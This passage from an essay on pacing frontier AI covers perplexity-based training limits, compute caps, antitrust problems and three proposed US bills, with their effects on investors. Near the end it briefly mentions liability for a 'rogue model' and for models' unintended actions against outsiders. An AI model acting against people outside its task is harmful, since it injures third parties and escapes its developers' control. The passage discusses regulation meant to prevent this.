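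A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower perplexity is better. Companies could agree, for example, not to train a model to a perplexity below 6, measured on a certain collection of text, until they had shown that their safeguards worked. Perplexity is attractive for such a rule because it is a single number that a company can calculate during pretraining, long before it has a product to sell.

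Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A company could stop pretraining just above the limit, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write software or carry out research. The model's abilities could grow a great deal while its score on the agreed text barely changed.

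These objections are serious, but they don't rule out using perplexity alongside other measures. Lifland would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance without judging how capable a model is, though the companies would have to open their records.

An agreed limit would reduce investors' fear that a rival will pull ahead during a safety delay. It would also make large investments in computing power riskier. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and a limit could leave it paying for machines it isn't allowed to use to train a stronger model. Investors would also want to know whose models were closest to the limit, because a limit that stopped one company before the others would shift customers between them.

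Any company could also leave a voluntary agreement once the limit became expensive, as Anthropic dropped its own promise in February. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law unless the government gives them permission. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slower one.

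### Three federal proposals

A federal law could bind every company that sells in the United States. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. They differ in ways that matter to investors, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

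| Proposal | What sets it apart | Likely effect on investors |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Lower costs of compliance, but little guidance on what would get a model blocked |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Revenue from new models would depend on the regulator's timetable, for competitors as well |
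| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Companies would pay for more of the harm they cause, and might have to leave some computing power unused |

All three would reduce how much a company loses to competitors when it delays a model for safety. In the earlier example, a company gained $5 billion by releasing a model three months early. If $4 billion of that came from customers it won from rivals, a rule that delayed everyone would cut the gain to $1 billion, and stockholders would favour delay once the risk of disaster exceeded 0.1%, rather than 0.5%. Companies the rule didn't cover, such as Chinese developers selling elsewhere, would weaken this effect.

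The MONITOR Act comes closest to the stopping rule described at the start. It would take the final decision away from people whose pay depends on the release. Investors could reasonably worry that a slow or politically biased regulator would keep safe products off the market. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training, but through a defined process that avoids secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how officials use it, because the science of measuring these risks is still weak.

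The SAFE AI Act would probably change the most for stockholders, because they would bear more of the damage from a rogue model. Amodei wants companies to be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". The draft appears to go further by covering unintended actions, so a company might have to pay for them even if it had been careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that new safety laws should not weaken existing liability, but thinks liability alone is not enough.

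Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, and it had just one. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and its members will have to reintroduce any bill that the old one has not passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it that January, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Until then, the power to stop a dangerous model will lie mainly with the companies and the states.
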